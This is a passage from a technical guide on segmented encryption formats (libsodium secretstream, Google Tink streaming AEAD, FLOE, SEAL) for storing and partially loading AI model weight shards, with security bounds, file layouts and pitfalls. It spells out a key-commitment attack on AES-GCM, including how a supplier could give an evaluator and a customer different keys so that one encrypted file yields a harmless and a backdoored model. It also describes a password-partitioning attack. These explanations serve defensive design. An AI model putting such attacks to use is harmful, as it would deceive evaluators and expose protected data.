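Each stream has 192 random bits, so one long-term key can encrypt practically any number of files. The software switches to a new key before the counter returns to zero, so the counter can't run out either.

Each secretstream chunk also contains an encrypted tag byte, and the value `TAG_FINAL` marks the end of the stream. STREAM's flag also marks the end, but the reader must determine the flag before decrypting, whereas a secretstream reader learns the tag by decrypting the chunk. The tag byte brings the overhead to 17 bytes per chunk.

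Since n depends on every earlier tag, libsodium can only decrypt a stream from the beginning. The tags are readable without the key, so a program could in principle use them to calculate n for a later chunk. But it would have to read a few bytes from every earlier chunk, and libsodium has no function for this. So secretstream would suit the 2 TB archive if the recipient always unpacks all of it, but not a shard from which each GPU loads a different part.

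The documentation's sample program writes decrypted data to the output file before confirming that the input is complete. It decrypts the input in chunks of 4,096 bytes and writes each one as soon as its authentication tag passes. If an attacker has truncated the input, the program returns an error code but leaves the incomplete output on disk, where a script that ignored the error could load it. To prevent this, the program could write to a temporary file and rename it only after reaching `TAG_FINAL`.

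## Tink streaming AEAD: a fresh key for every file

Tink encrypts a file's segments as STREAM does, but it derives a separate key for each file from one long-lived main key that the developer keeps. Two files can safely share a 7-byte prefix because their keys differ.

A developer could also avoid repeating prefixes by using a counter, but Hoang and Shen point out that routers lose their count when they reboot and busy servers can't easily keep a shared counter synchronized. A cluster in which 400 workers each write a shard has a similar problem.

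### Deriving the file key

Tink derives the key with HKDF, a standard function built on the keyed hash HMAC. HKDF takes the main key, a random salt and the caller's associated data. With SHA-256 as the hash, the calculation is

R = HMAC(salt, main key)

file key = HMAC(R, associated data ‖ 1), cut to 16 or 32 bytes

Someone without the main key can't predict the result, and a leaked file key exposes only its own file.

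The associated data might be `model-7/step-12000/shard-0007`. If the reader supplies a different name, HKDF produces a different key and every segment fails its tag check. If an attacker swaps two complete shards, the loader detects the swap at the first segment it reads, wherever that segment is in the file. Plain STREAM gives this protection only if every segment's associated data includes the name.

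The salt is as long as the file key. With a 16-byte salt and the 7-byte prefix, each file has 184 random bits, so the chance that any two of f files share both values is about f^2/2^185. The training job that saved 400 shards every hour for a year had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of a repeated prefix under plain STREAM. With Tink, the salt and prefix would both have to repeat, and the chance of that is about 2^-141.

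### The AES-GCM-HKDF format

Tink's main format is called AES-GCM-HKDF. This is how a 5 GB shard looks on disk with a 16-byte file key and 1 MiB segments, according to the specification that Google publishes:

| Offset | Length in bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Header length (24) |
| 1 | 16 | Salt |
| 17 | 7 | Prefix |
| 24 | 1,048,536 | Segment 0, ciphertext |
| 1,048,560 | 16 | Segment 0, tag |
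| 1,048,576 | 1,048,560 | Segment 1, ciphertext |
| 2,097,136 | 16 | Segment 1, tag |
| 2,097,152 | 4,997,513,216 | Segments 2 to 4,767, each laid out like segment 1 |
| 4,999,610,368 | 465,944 | Segment 4,768, ciphertext |
| 5,000,076,312 | 16 | Segment 4,768, tag |

The shard grows by 76,328 bytes. Tink counts the tag as part of the segment size, so a 1 MiB segment holds slightly less than 1 MiB of weights. Segment 0 also includes the header, so every later segment starts at an exact multiple of 1 MiB and is easy to find. With a 32-byte file key, the salt is also 32 bytes, the header is 40 bytes, and segment 0 holds 1,048,520 bytes of weights.

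The nonces have the same layout as in the STREAM example (prefix, 4-byte segment number, last-segment byte), and the file doesn't store them. The AES-GCM calls take no associated data, because HKDF has already mixed it into the key.

The header has no tag and doesn't need one, because decryption fails if an attacker changes the salt or the prefix. A changed salt makes the reader derive the wrong key, and a changed prefix makes it calculate the wrong nonces. The key's settings determine the length byte, which Google's *Tink Wire Format* advises readers to check independently. The header doesn't identify the main key, so a company with several main keys has to record which one it used or let Tink try each key in a set.

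### The AES-CTR-HMAC variant

Tink's other format has the same header and divides the file in the same way, but it replaces AES-GCM with two separate operations. Google's *AES-CTR HMAC Streaming AEAD* gives the steps:

1. HKDF produces 32 bytes more than before. Tink uses the first 16 or 32 bytes as an AES key and the other 32 as an HMAC key.
2. For each segment, Tink forms the same 12-byte nonce and appends four zero bytes. It encrypts the segment with AES in counter mode, starting from this 16-byte value.
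3. It computes HMAC over the 16-byte value and the ciphertext, and appends the result as the tag.

The tag can be between 10 and 32 bytes long with SHA-256, or up to 64 with SHA-512.

Google describes AES-CTR-HMAC as the more conservative option and AES-GCM-HKDF as the faster one. AES-CTR-HMAC protects its authentication key better. If a nonce repeats, an attacker still gets the XOR of two plaintext segments but can't recover the HMAC key, whereas with GCM they could recover the authentication key H. A successful forgery doesn't reveal the HMAC key either, and forgeries don't become easier as segments get longer.

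It doesn't improve the limit on total data, because both formats use AES in counter mode. Tink already makes repeated nonces very unlikely, so a loader that has to keep many GPUs supplied is probably better off with AES-GCM, which is faster.

### How large a file can be

The segment number has 4 bytes, so a file can have at most 2^32 segments. With AES-GCM-HKDF, segments of S bytes and a 24-byte header, the largest file is

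2^32 × (S − 16) − 24 bytes

For 4 KiB segments, the limit is 17.5 TB, so the 2 TB archive fits and uses about 11% of it. For 1 MiB segments, the limit is 4.5 PB, or just under 2^52 bytes.

Google's overview of streaming AEAD gives the limit for 1 MiB segments as about 2^51 bytes, half the correct value. Its formula, 2^32 × (2^20 − 16), is right, but the result is about 2^52 bytes, because the 16 bytes per segment subtract only 64 GiB in total. The error looks like a slip in the exponent, and it is harmless because nobody will lose data by assuming a lower limit.

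Elsewhere on the same page, Google dangerously overstates the maximum file size for the 1 MB AES-GCM-HKDF key types. It gives the limit as 2^64 bytes, over 4,000 times what the format allows. Even the largest segment size that Tink accepts, 2^31 − 1 bytes, would limit files to less than 2^63 bytes.

In Tink's Java and Go versions before 1.4.0, the segment number in AES-GCM-HKDF could overflow. Google's *Known Issues in Tink* warns that this could leak plaintext or key material. If the number wraps around to zero, segment 2^32 gets the same nonce as segment 0 under the same key. The 2 TB archive would have reached that point only with segments smaller than about 480 bytes. Later C++ code by Google (2019) counts the segments before decrypting and rejects a file with too many.

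If the attacker's advantage must stay very small, AES's limit on data per key is stricter than the format's. A 4.5 PB file has about 2^48 blocks under one key, so the bound on that advantage is about 2^-33. To keep the bound below 2^-50, each file must be smaller than 12 TB.

### What Google claims

Google promises that an attacker learns nothing about the plaintext except its length and can't change it undetected, even if they can submit their own ciphertexts for decryption. Encrypting the same file twice gives different ciphertexts, so an observer can't tell that two stored checkpoints are identical.

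The authentication strength is at least 80 bits, which matches the shortest tag AES-CTR-HMAC permits, 10 bytes. AES-GCM-HKDF always uses 16-byte tags, which are much harder to forge.

One main key can encrypt at least 2^64 files. Google derives this figure from the 184 random bits and a tolerated risk of 2^-32 that they repeat. The figure is cautious, since the risk is 2^-57 at 2^64 files and reaches 2^-32 at about 2^76 files.

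Tink's stated guarantee is that no attack with up to 2^32 chosen plaintexts or ciphertexts succeeds with probability above 2^-32. If one chosen plaintext means one file, this can't hold for every file size the format allows. With 2^32 files of 4.5 PB each, the bounds on an attack's success probability due to data volume add up to about one half. The sum stays below 2^-32 if the files are no larger than about 97 GB. The 5 GB shards are well under that size, and a developer with 2 TB archives could encrypt about 10 million of them before the sum exceeded 2^-32.

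### A definition for reading out of order

Google's documentation describes streaming AEAD as nOAE-secure, but the nOAE definition assumes the reader decrypts a file from start to finish. Hoang and Shen's reviewers told them that people mainly used Tink's streaming encryption for large files, where a reader often wants only a part. Hoang and Shen therefore defined *nOAE2*, which covers random-access decryption.

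In the nOAE2 game, an attacker faces many users with independent keys. The attacker chooses files and sees either their real encryptions or random bytes. The attacker can also submit an encrypted file with a list of segment numbers and learn whether all the listed segments are valid. In the random version, the answer is always no. Returning genuine segments in their original places doesn't count, so a "yes" means the attacker has produced a forgery.

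A scheme can be secure under nOAE and fail completely under nOAE2. Hoang and Shen construct an example by changing STREAM so that the encrypter releases, along with the last segment (segment i), an extra ciphertext that is valid as an ordinary segment i + 1. A reader who starts at the beginning never accepts the extra ciphertext, because the attacker has no valid ordinary segment i to put before it, but a reader who jumps straight to segment i + 1 always accepts it.

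STREAM itself satisfies nOAE2, and so does Tink's scheme, which Hoang and Shen call SE1. For SE1 they prove

advantage against SE1 ≤ advantage against the cipher + advantage against the key derivation

The proof first replaces the key-derivation function, HKDF, with a truly random function. An attacker who can tell the difference has broken HKDF. Each combination of main key, salt and associated data then has its own independent random key. No nonce repeats under any of these keys, so an attacker who can still break the scheme has broken AES-GCM.

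The nOAE2 game still requires the encrypter to process segments in order, so its guarantee doesn't extend to software that encrypts the segments of one file in parallel, as Fábrega, Len and colleagues point out in *Random-Access AEAD for Fast Lightweight Online Encryption*. They prove that STREAM is secure in that case too. Since Tink runs STREAM under a derived key, its format should also be secure when segments are encrypted in parallel. Their objections to Tink, which led them to design FLOE, concern US government rules on nonces and Tink's lack of key commitment.

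### Why a random prefix still helps

The prefix is still useful when every file has its own key, because it limits the key-guessing attack described earlier. That attack tests one guessed key against every file that starts with the same nonce. If the prefixes differ, each guess tests only the files that share one prefix.

Hoang and Shen put the attacker's advantage against AES-GCM in Tink at roughly

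((d + 128)(p + q) + 128σ) / 2^k + σ·c·ℓ / 2^128

Here p is the number of AES calculations the attacker makes, q the number of files and decryption attempts, σ the total data, ℓ the length of the longest file and k the length of the file keys in bits. At most c files share a salt, and at most d file keys share a prefix.

Random choice keeps both c and d small. Hoang and Shen show that c is at most 5 for up to 2^95 files, except with probability 2^-64. For up to about 2^61 files, d is at most 224, except with probability 2^-56.

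For a million files, 128-bit keys and 2^80 guesses, the key-guessing term is about 2^-39.5. If every file had the same prefix, d would be a million and the term would be 2^-28, about 2,800 times higher. Tink's actual risk is lower than either figure because a million random prefixes will almost certainly all be different, so each guess tests only one file and the attack succeeds with probability 2^-48.

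If main keys have only 128 bits, an attacker might also guess them in the same way, and random prefixes don't improve that part of the proof. Hoang and Shen suspect that this comes from their method of proof and not from a real attack, but they still recommend a 256-bit main key. The file keys can still be 128 bits, and Tink's format permits this combination.

### SE2 and SE3

SE1 loses its extra protection if the salt is random but the prefix is stuck at one value, perhaps because of a faulty random number generator. Nonces still don't repeat under the same key, but d rises to the number of files. A stuck salt would be worse, because files with the same associated data would share a key and only the 7-byte prefix would distinguish their nonces.

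Hoang and Shen propose two schemes that need only unique values, not random ones:

| Scheme | Value in the header | What the derivation produces | Prefix in the nonces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE1 (Tink) | Salt R and prefix P | File key from R | P |
| SE2 | One value N | File key and prefix from N | The derived prefix |
| SE3 | Salt R and prefix P | File key and mask X from R | P ⊕ X |

In SE2 and SE3, the main key determines the nonce prefix, so the prefixes look random even if the header values come from a counter.

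Hoang and Shen recommended that Tink switch to SE3. They also suggested a faster way to derive the keys, using four to six AES calls instead of HMAC. The speedup hardly matters for weights, because Tink derives one key per file and encrypting each 1 MiB segment takes about 65,000 AES calls.

They would also remove the associated data from the key derivation and authenticate it with a segment instead, again for speed. Tink's method is safer for a loader that reads single tensors because it automatically ties the name to every segment.

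Tink hasn't adopted SE2 or SE3. In Google's current specification, the header still contains the prefix, which goes into the nonces unchanged. Tink's *Interface StreamingAead*, which documents the Java version, lists no newer scheme. The reason may be that existing versions couldn't read the new format.

Developers can avoid the problem by choosing a 256-bit key type. With `AES256_GCM_HKDF_1MB`, the million-file attack succeeds with probability about 2^-156, even if the prefix never changes. Google recommends the 128-bit `AES128_GCM_HKDF_1MB` for most uses, but the larger key may be a better choice for weights that must stay secret for years. It adds 16 bytes to each file and makes encryption somewhat slower.

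### Rules for applications

As with age, a segment can't be safely rewritten in place, because encrypting the changed segment under the same file key would repeat its nonce. Tink therefore has no function for editing or appending. Changing a 50 MB matrix means encrypting again the whole 5 GB shard or 2 TB archive that contains it. Checkpoints rarely need such edits, but for data that does change, *Random-Access Authenticated Encryption* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a draft format that allows them.

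The ban on rewriting prevents attackers from restoring old versions of single segments. As with plain STREAM, they can still replace the whole file with a complete old one. Google correctly warns of this in the Java documentation, but also writes that the ban prevents attackers from restoring a previous version of the file.

Tink doesn't store the associated data, so the reader has to supply exactly the same bytes that were used for encryption. A loader should build them from the identity of the shard it intends to load. If it reads them from a file next to the ciphertext, an attacker can swap both together. A developer who uses the storage path as associated data has to remember the original path after moving the file.

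**Forking a process while it is encrypting can cause nonce reuse.** Google notes that implementations may not be fork-safe. On Linux, a forked process starts as a copy of its parent. If the parent is partway through writing an encrypted file, both processes have the same file key, prefix and segment number, and may encrypt different data under the same nonce. Python training jobs often fork worker processes, so each worker should open its encrypting stream after the fork.

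An application loses Tink's protection against truncation if it treats a decryption error as the end of the file. If an attacker cuts the shard after segment 3,000, the last-segment flag makes that segment fail its tag check, and Tink reports an error. If the application's reading loop stops at any error without checking the cause, it keeps the segments already decrypted and treats them as the complete shard.

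The mistake is easy to make in C++ because Tink also reports the end of the file as an error. After verifying the last segment, Google's code (2019) returns the status `OUT_OF_RANGE` with the message "EOF". A failed tag check returns a different status, so the program has to compare the status codes. But `OUT_OF_RANGE` doesn't guarantee that the shard is complete, because Tink can also pass on that status from the storage layer when a middle segment comes back too short.

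Java makes the distinction clearer because its seekable reader returns −1 at the end of the file, after checking the last segment's tag, and throws an exception if a tag is wrong.

The reported file size is also unreliable. Google (2018) warns that `size()` in C++ returns an unverified value, which is wrong if someone has truncated the file. Reading the last segment is the only way to confirm the size.

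### Which versions can seek

Although Tink's format allows random access in any language, its libraries don't all offer it:

| Language | How a program reads | Can it jump to a position? |
|---|---|---|
| Java | Seekable channel | Yes, except on Android 6 and older |
| C++ | Random-access stream | Yes, and from several threads at once |
| Go | Ordinary reader | No |
| Python | File-like object | Apparently not |
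| Objective-C | No streaming encryption | No |

Both seekable versions need the size of the encrypted file first, so the C++ version can't read a checkpoint that another process is still writing. Java also has an ordinary input stream, whose `skip()` function may decrypt everything it skips.

The Go interface in Debian's *streamingaead.go* takes a plain reader, which can only move forward. Google describes Python's equivalent as a file-like object that decrypts the data it reads. Google's *Primitives supported by language* lists streaming AEAD for both languages but does not cover seeking.

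The gap in Python is inconvenient because most programs that load weights are written in it. A developer can call the C++ library from Python or write a small reader for the format. The reader needs one HKDF call per file and one AES-GCM call per segment, and Python's *cryptography* package provides both. The developer should test the reader on files that Tink has encrypted, including truncated ones, which it must reject.

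## FLOE: streaming encryption with random nonces and approved modules

STREAM and Tink build each nonce from a prefix, a segment number and an end flag. Some organisations can't use such nonces. US federal agencies must protect sensitive data with encryption that meets FIPS 140-3, a government standard for *cryptographic modules*, the libraries or devices that do the encrypting. Many private customers ask the same of their suppliers. A module is validated once a laboratory has tested it and the government has approved the result.

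FLOE (Fast Lightweight Online Encryption) is a file format for organisations in this position. Fábrega and colleagues designed it with the cloud data company Snowflake, which had found STREAM and Tink unsuitable. FLOE lets the module generate a random nonce for every segment, and ties each segment to its position in the file by other means.

### What the nonce rules allow

Section C.H of the official guidance on FIPS 140-3 lists the ways a module may form AES-GCM nonces. The simplest is to draw 96 random bits from a validated random number generator. A module may also use deterministic nonces, but only with a prescribed structure. Fábrega and colleagues argue that STREAM and Tink fit neither option because they need the segment number and end flag inside the nonce.

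They appear to be right. In Dworkin's deterministic nonces, one part identifies the device and the rest counts the calls. STREAM's nonces look similar, but their prefix is usually random and doesn't identify a device, and their last byte is a flag. Dworkin also lets a module start from a random 96-bit value and add 1 for each call. STREAM doesn't do this either, because its flag takes up the last byte and each new segment raises the nonce by 256.

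This doesn't make STREAM's nonces unsafe. C.H also accepts the nonces of certain internet protocols, and NIST added TLS 1.3 to them in September 2025, according to its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*. A TLS 1.3 nonce is a counter XORed with a fixed secret offset, so it has as much structure as STREAM's. NIST accepts it because TLS 1.3 is a listed protocol, which STREAM isn't. Nobody seems to have publicly disputed the claim that STREAM and Tink fail the rules. Still, NIST amended C.H five times between 2021 and 2025, so a developer who prefers Tink should ask a testing laboratory about the current text before ruling it out.

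A favourable answer wouldn't help with modules that refuse to take a nonce from the caller, as many validated ones do. Some hardware devices generate the nonce themselves, and programs usually talk to them through an interface called PKCS #11. Version 3.0 of that interface added functions with which the device generates a nonce and returns it, as Daniel explained on the standard's mailing list in *FIPS and GCM*. Earlier versions required vendors' own extensions for this. A program that gets its nonces this way can't run STREAM, because it can't control what they contain.

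FIPS also restricts how software may derive one key from another. Approved functions include those based on HMAC, KMAC and CMAC. Fábrega and colleagues say this excludes DNDK-GCM, which addresses the problem of too few random nonces per key.

### How FLOE encrypts a file

A developer could adapt STREAM by storing a random nonce with each segment and moving the segment number and end flag into the associated data. But with random nonces, one key may encrypt only 2^32 segments, and STREAM uses the same key for every file, so all files would share that limit. With Tink's per-file keys, the limit would apply to each file separately. FLOE also changes the key within a file, after every 2^r segments.

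In the pseudocode below, K is the long-lived main key and G is the caller's associated data, such as the shard's name. F is a key-derivation function, which in the AES-GCM version of FLOE is the expand step of HKDF with SHA-384.

```
start_encryption(K, G):
    N ← a random value for this file
    T ← F(K, parameters ‖ N ‖ "HEADER_TAG:" ‖ G)
    message_key ← F(K, parameters ‖ N ‖ "MESSAGE_KEY:" ‖ G)
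    write parameters, N and T as the header

encrypt_segment(i, last, M):
    e ← i with its lowest r bits set to 0
    segment_key ← F(message_key,
                    parameters ‖ N ‖ "DEK:" ‖ e as 8 bytes ‖ G)
    A ← i as 8 bytes ‖ last as 1 byte
    C ← AES-GCM-Encrypt(segment_key, random nonce, A, M)
    marker ← FFFFFFFF if last = 0, otherwise the record's length
    write marker ‖ C            (C includes the nonce and tag)

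start_decryption(K, G):
    read parameters, N and T
    if T ≠ F(K, parameters ‖ N ‖ "HEADER_TAG:" ‖ G):
        stop with an error
    compute message_key as above

decrypt_segment(i, last, marker ‖ C):
    if marker does not match last and the length: stop with an error
    compute segment_key and A as above
    return AES-GCM-Decrypt(segment_key, A, C), or FAIL
```

With r = 20, segments 0 to 1,048,575 share a key, and segment 1,048,576 uses the next one. If the segments are 1 MiB long, each key covers 1 TiB. The 2 TB archive then needs two segment keys. A 5 GB shard needs only one, so it never reaches the key change that distinguishes FLOE from Tink.

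If an attacker moves a segment within the file, the reader computes different associated data from the new position and the tag check fails. The same happens if the attacker truncates the file and presents a non-final segment as the last one. A segment from another file fails the check because that file has a different N and so a different key.

The 4-byte marker helps a reader find the end of the stream. No tag covers it directly, but an attacker gains nothing by editing it. A false marker makes the reader set the wrong end flag in the associated data, so the tag check fails.

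The reader uses the header tag T to check the main key, the file's name and the parameters before it decrypts any weights. Tink detects a wrong name or key only when the first segment fails, and it can't tell a wrong key from damaged data, as FLOE can. Fábrega and colleagues define nine error messages, including ones for a bad header, a segment of the wrong length and a failed tag. Detailed errors can leak secrets, as the padding attacks on TLS showed, but only two of FLOE's nine depend on secret keys, those for a wrong header tag and a failed segment tag. An attacker could predict the other seven from the stored file and the position being read.

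The message key is a precaution. If it leaks, the attacker can read one file but learns nothing about K. So a company can keep K in an isolated module that only starts the encryption or decryption of each file, and give each inference server the message keys for the shards it has to load. FLOE was designed for this division of work, and it also suits hardware devices too slow to encrypt terabytes themselves.

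Each segment grows by 32 bytes: 4 for the marker, 12 for the nonce and 16 for the tag. A 5 GB shard split into 4,769 segments of up to 1 MiB grows by about 153 KB, which is twice as much as with Tink but only 0.003% of the shard's size.

### Writing segments in parallel

Suppose 400 training workers each hold part of the 2 TB archive and write their parts at the same time. Segment 1,000,000 may then be encrypted before segment 5. Hoang and Shen's nOAE2 definition doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that segments are encrypted in order.

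Fábrega and colleagues show that this gap is real by building a scheme that is secure in order but insecure out of order. It encrypts like STREAM but attaches two extra strings to every segment. The first is a random-looking password for that position, computed with a secret key that differs for each file. The second is normally random, but it is all zeros if the segment's plaintext equals the password for the *next* position.

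If the encrypter works in order, the password for position 6 appears only after segment 5 is finished, too late to use. Starting again doesn't help, because a new file has new passwords. But an attacker who can choose the order asks for segment 6 first, reads its password, and submits it as the plaintext of segment 5. The zeros appear, so the attacker knows that this is a real encryption and not random data. Nobody would design such a scheme on purpose, and this one reveals only that fact, but a scheme with the same trapdoor could output the key instead.

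The replacement definition is *ra-ROR*, for random-access real-or-random. The attacker faces many users with independent keys and can start any number of files. They can request the encryption of any segment of any file, in any order, switching between files, and can submit altered segments for decryption at any position. In the real game they get true answers, while in the random game every encryption returns random bytes and every decryption fails. A scheme is secure if the attacker can't tell which game they are in. They may not submit a genuine segment for decryption at its original position, since the result would reveal which game it is.

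ra-ROR implies nOAE2, because encrypting in order is one of the orders an attacker may choose. STREAM satisfies a version of it that leaves out the header check, which STREAM doesn't have. The proof is short: each STREAM segment depends only on the key, the prefix, its number and its flag, so the order of the calls makes no difference to any ciphertext. Tink's scheme passes by the same argument, with an extra term for the key derivation. Parallel writing is therefore no reason to prefer FLOE.

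All these schemes require that nobody encrypts the same position of a file twice with different data. Parallel jobs can easily break this rule. If a worker crashes halfway through a segment and restarts after the weights in memory have changed, it encrypts new data for an old position. Under STREAM or Tink, the two versions share a nonce, which can expose the weights to an attacker who saved both. FLOE's proof doesn't cover this case either, but the damage should be smaller because the second version has a new random nonce. The attacker could choose which of the two valid versions to serve but wouldn't learn their contents.

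A second mistake is to mark two segments as last. If one worker wrongly sets the flag on segment 3,000, an attacker can cut the file there and it will pass as complete. The Rust library *fast-floe* reduces this risk by computing every segment's position, size and end flag in advance from the total length. That works well for checkpoints, whose size is known before writing starts. When using the library's interface for parallel work, the caller must still handle each position exactly once, leave no gaps and write nothing after the end.

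### Files that open under two keys

AES-GCM lacks *key commitment*: someone who knows two keys can make a single ciphertext that decrypts without an error under both.

The construction needs only one equation. Let the two keys have GHASH keys H and H′, and let the chosen nonce give the tag masks M and M′. The attacker fills in every ciphertext block except one, which we can call X. In GHASH, X is multiplied by some power j of the GHASH key. With R and R′ for the sum of all the other terms under each key, the two tags agree if

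X·H^j ⊕ R ⊕ M = X·H′^j ⊕ R′ ⊕ M′

and the attacker solves for the missing block:

X = (R ⊕ R′ ⊕ M ⊕ M′) / (H^j ⊕ H′^j)

The finished ciphertext has a single tag that is valid under both keys, and it decrypts to a different plaintext under each. The attacker can choose what each block decrypts to under one key, but the same block then decrypts to noise under the other. Both plaintexts are therefore useful only in a file format that lets the reader skip the noise. Safetensors is poorly suited to this because its header would have to parse under both keys.

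The danger comes from dishonest senders. A supplier could send the same encrypted model file to an evaluator and a customer, but give each a different key. If the format allows the file to decrypt to a different model under each key, the evaluator could test a harmless model while the customer runs one with a backdoor, even though the hashes of their encrypted files match.

This poses little risk to a lab that stores its own weights under its own random keys. An attacker with access to the storage doesn't know any of the keys, and anyone who does could simply encrypt a false checkpoint. Snowflake's public description of the project, *Fast Lightweight Online Encryption (FLOE)*, likewise says the problem arises in "certain limited protocols".

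Keys derived from passwords are an exception. The equation above extends to many keys, with one free block for each, so a single 1 MiB segment could be valid under tens of thousands of candidate passwords. An attacker who gets a loader to try decrypting the segment learns from the result whether the real password is among them. The attacker can then repeat this with smaller groups, finding a weak password in far fewer attempts than by testing candidates one at a time.

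STREAM is only as committing as the cipher it uses, so it doesn't commit with AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305. Tink's AES-GCM-HKDF format doesn't commit either. Tink's AES-CTR-HMAC format does, according to Fábrega and colleagues, because it derives the encryption and authentication keys from the same secret. A developer who relies on this should choose long tags, because someone who can choose the keys can find two that give the same 10-byte tag after about 2^40 attempts.

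In FLOE, the header tag commits to the main key, whichever cipher encrypts the segments. A file opens under two main keys only if F gives the same 32-byte tag for both, and finding such a pair should take about 2^128 attempts. The header commits to N and the associated data in the same way, so a file can't open under two names either.

The header doesn't commit to segment positions. Fábrega and colleagues point out that, with AES-GCM, someone who knows the main key could make one encrypted segment that is valid at two positions. Adding the position to each segment would prevent this but take 9 more bytes.

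The gap is narrower than their description suggests. Two positions in the same run of 2^r segments share a segment key, and the encrypted segment includes its nonce, so H and M are the same at both positions. The two tags then differ by the difference in associated data times a power of H, which is nonzero unless H is zero. The trick therefore works only between positions with different segment keys. With 1 MiB segments, a 5 GB shard has only one segment key, and the 2 TB archive has two.

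### How much data one main key can protect

FLOE's proof bounds an attacker's advantage by the advantage against AES-GCM and against the key derivation, plus 2^-256 for each attempt to guess a header tag. For realistic amounts of data, the significant terms are the usual ones for nonce collisions and total data, summed over all segment keys.

Take 1 MiB segments and r = 20, the example that Fábrega and colleagues use. One segment key encrypts 2^20 segments, or 2^36 blocks:

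nonce collisions: (2^20)^2 / 2^97 = 2^-57

total data: (2^36)^2 / 2^129 = 2^-57

Together that is 2^-56 for every TiB. The sum reaches 2^-32 after 2^24 segment keys, which is 2^64 bytes, or 18 EB.

Fábrega and colleagues give twice as much, about 2^65 bytes, and Snowflake repeats their figure. The difference seems to come from a units error. Their formula takes the segment length in bits, but their example uses 2^20, the length in bytes, which makes the term for total data 64 times too small. The error is harmless because nobody is likely to encrypt 18 EB of weights under one key.

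But it does affect their advice on segment size. They conclude that longer segments always improve security when several segments share a key. With the units corrected, this holds only up to about 1 MiB, beyond which the total amount of data becomes the larger risk. For 1 PiB of data and r = 20, the bound is about 2^-39 with 4 KiB segments, 2^-46 with 1 MiB and 2^-44 with 8 MiB.

For checkpoints of the size considered here, FLOE's limits are no better than Tink's. The 2 TB archive has a bound of about 2^-55 in either format. FLOE has a better bound for much larger files. Doubling the size of a file encrypted under a single key quadruples the bound, but when a FLOE file is large enough to use several segment keys, doubling its size only doubles the bound. A file of 4.5 PB, the largest that Tink allows with 1 MiB segments, has a bound of about 2^-33 in Tink and 2^-44 in FLOE. The planned default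 limit for FLOE is 2^40 segments per file, 256 times Tink's limit.

### Speed

FLOE does more work than one long AES-GCM call because it derives keys and, for every segment, generates a nonce and computes a tag. A 5 GB shard in 1 MiB segments with r = 20 needs one segment key and 4,769 nonces, which is few compared with the 312.5 million blocks to encrypt.

Fábrega and colleagues measured the effect on a laptop with an Apple M1 Pro chip. They encrypted a 1 GB message with segments of 4 KB, 32 KB, 256 KB and 1 MB and with r from 0 to 25, and took the median of five runs for each combination. At every segment size, encryption was noticeably slower when each segment had its own key. With 4 KB segments, that meant deriving 262,144 keys. At r = 5 the number fell to 8,192, and deriving them took little time compared with the encryption itself. Very short segments also slowed encryption because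 each one needs a new random nonce, but this slowdown soon faded as segments became larger.

*fast-floe* reports speeds for newer processors. These are its results with the default encryption library, when the program overwrites its input buffer:

| Processor | Segment size | Encryption (GiB/s) | Decryption (GiB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M3 | 1 MiB | 8.61 | 8.76 |
| Apple M3 | 4 KiB | 7.39 | 7.52 |
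| AMD Ryzen 9950X | 1 MiB | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| AMD Ryzen 9950X | 4 KiB | 10.15 | 11.31 |

With 1 MiB segments, FLOE's speed was within about 1% of plain AES-256-GCM's on the Apple chip and within about 5% on the AMD chip for three of the four encryption libraries tested. With 4 KiB segments, it was up to 15% slower on the Apple chip and up to 45% slower on the AMD chip.

A weight loader would use the random-access reader, which has more overhead. On the AMD processor, this reader decrypted ranges from a file with 1 MiB segments at 9.48 GiB/s, fast enough to decrypt a 5 GB shard in half a second. Reading the shard from storage at 1 GB/s would take ten times as long.

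### Implementations and use

Snowflake was about to put FLOE into production when Fábrega and colleagues released their paper in December 2025. Snowflake has since listed a Java version that it uses in its client-side code, which runs on customers' machines. It also publishes a specification, test data and reference code in several languages, but describes the reference code as teaching material and gives no warranty for production use.

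Snowflake lists a Zig implementation of FLOE by Frank Denis, and there are at least three in Rust. *fast-floe* supports four encryption libraries, and files written with one can be read with any of the others. Snowflake's own *floe-rs*, by Jelić (2026), is an early version. A third, *FLOE*, carries a warning that it isn't ready for production. To be FIPS-compliant, a FLOE implementation has to run on a validated module, and someone has to check that the module generates the nonces.

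Snowflake says no security issues have been found in the design, and no outside criticism seems to have appeared, but that is weak evidence for a format less than a year old. The proof is stronger evidence, because it is simple and rests on AES-GCM and HMAC, which cryptographers have studied for decades. A lab that doesn't need validated modules has to weigh FLOE's other main benefits, key commitment and the early header check, against Tink's longer record.

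FLOE depends heavily on its random number generator. If someone restores a snapshot of a virtual machine, the generator may repeat its earlier output, and two files could get the same N and nonces. If the files also have the same name and main key, an attacker gets the XOR of their contents.

Sullivan addresses this in the March 2026 version of the draft format that permits editing. Like FLOE, the format stores a commitment to the key at the start, changes keys every 2^r segments, and authenticates each segment's number and end flag. One of its modes also mixes a hash of the plaintext into each nonce, so that different data get different nonces even if the random generator repeats an output. This mode requires the encrypter to read each segment twice, and a module that must generate its own nonces couldn't use it.

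The same draft wrongly says that STREAM doesn't allow random access because reading segment 1000 requires verifying segments 0 to 999 first. That is true of CHAIN, but STREAM computes each nonce directly from the segment number. By July, Sullivan had named the construction SEAL and defined write-once, append-only and editable variants. Sullivan (2026), in *SEAL Cipher Suites and Instantiations*, adds specific combinations of ciphers and settings. The main draft was still an individual proposal that month, and Sullivan had not yet placed it in any of the publication streams for internet standards documents.

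## Reading and verifying part of an encrypted shard

The loader for a GPU that holds a sixteenth of a model reads only the tensors that GPU needs. If the weights are in object storage, it uses ranged requests, each of which fetches one run of bytes from one stored file. Segmented encryption still allows this, because each segment can be decrypted and verified separately. But the loader first has to work out which encrypted bytes contain the tensor, and it has to make one or two checks that happen automatically when it reads the whole file.

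### From a tensor to a byte range

Let S be the size of an encrypted segment, T the length of its tag and H the length of the file's header. In Tink's AES-GCM-HKDF format, a segment holds S − T bytes of plaintext, except that segment 0 also has to fit the header. The byte at plaintext offset x is therefore in segment number

floor((x + H) / (S − T))

The remainder of the division is the byte's position within the segment, except in segment 0, where the position is x. The formula treats the header as H bytes of plaintext at the start of the file. In the encrypted file, segment i starts at i·S, and the ciphertext of segment 0 starts at H, after the header. Google's C++ reader uses the same formula, with an extra term for any data stored before the header.

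For example, a 5 GB shard might have 1 MiB segments, a 24-byte Tink header, and a 100 MiB tensor that starts exactly 3 GiB into the plaintext. If the Safetensors header takes up 4,096 bytes, including its length field, it lists the tensor's offsets as [3221221376, 3326078976]. The loader adds 4,096 to each to get its position in the plaintext, because Safetensors measures offsets from the end of the header.

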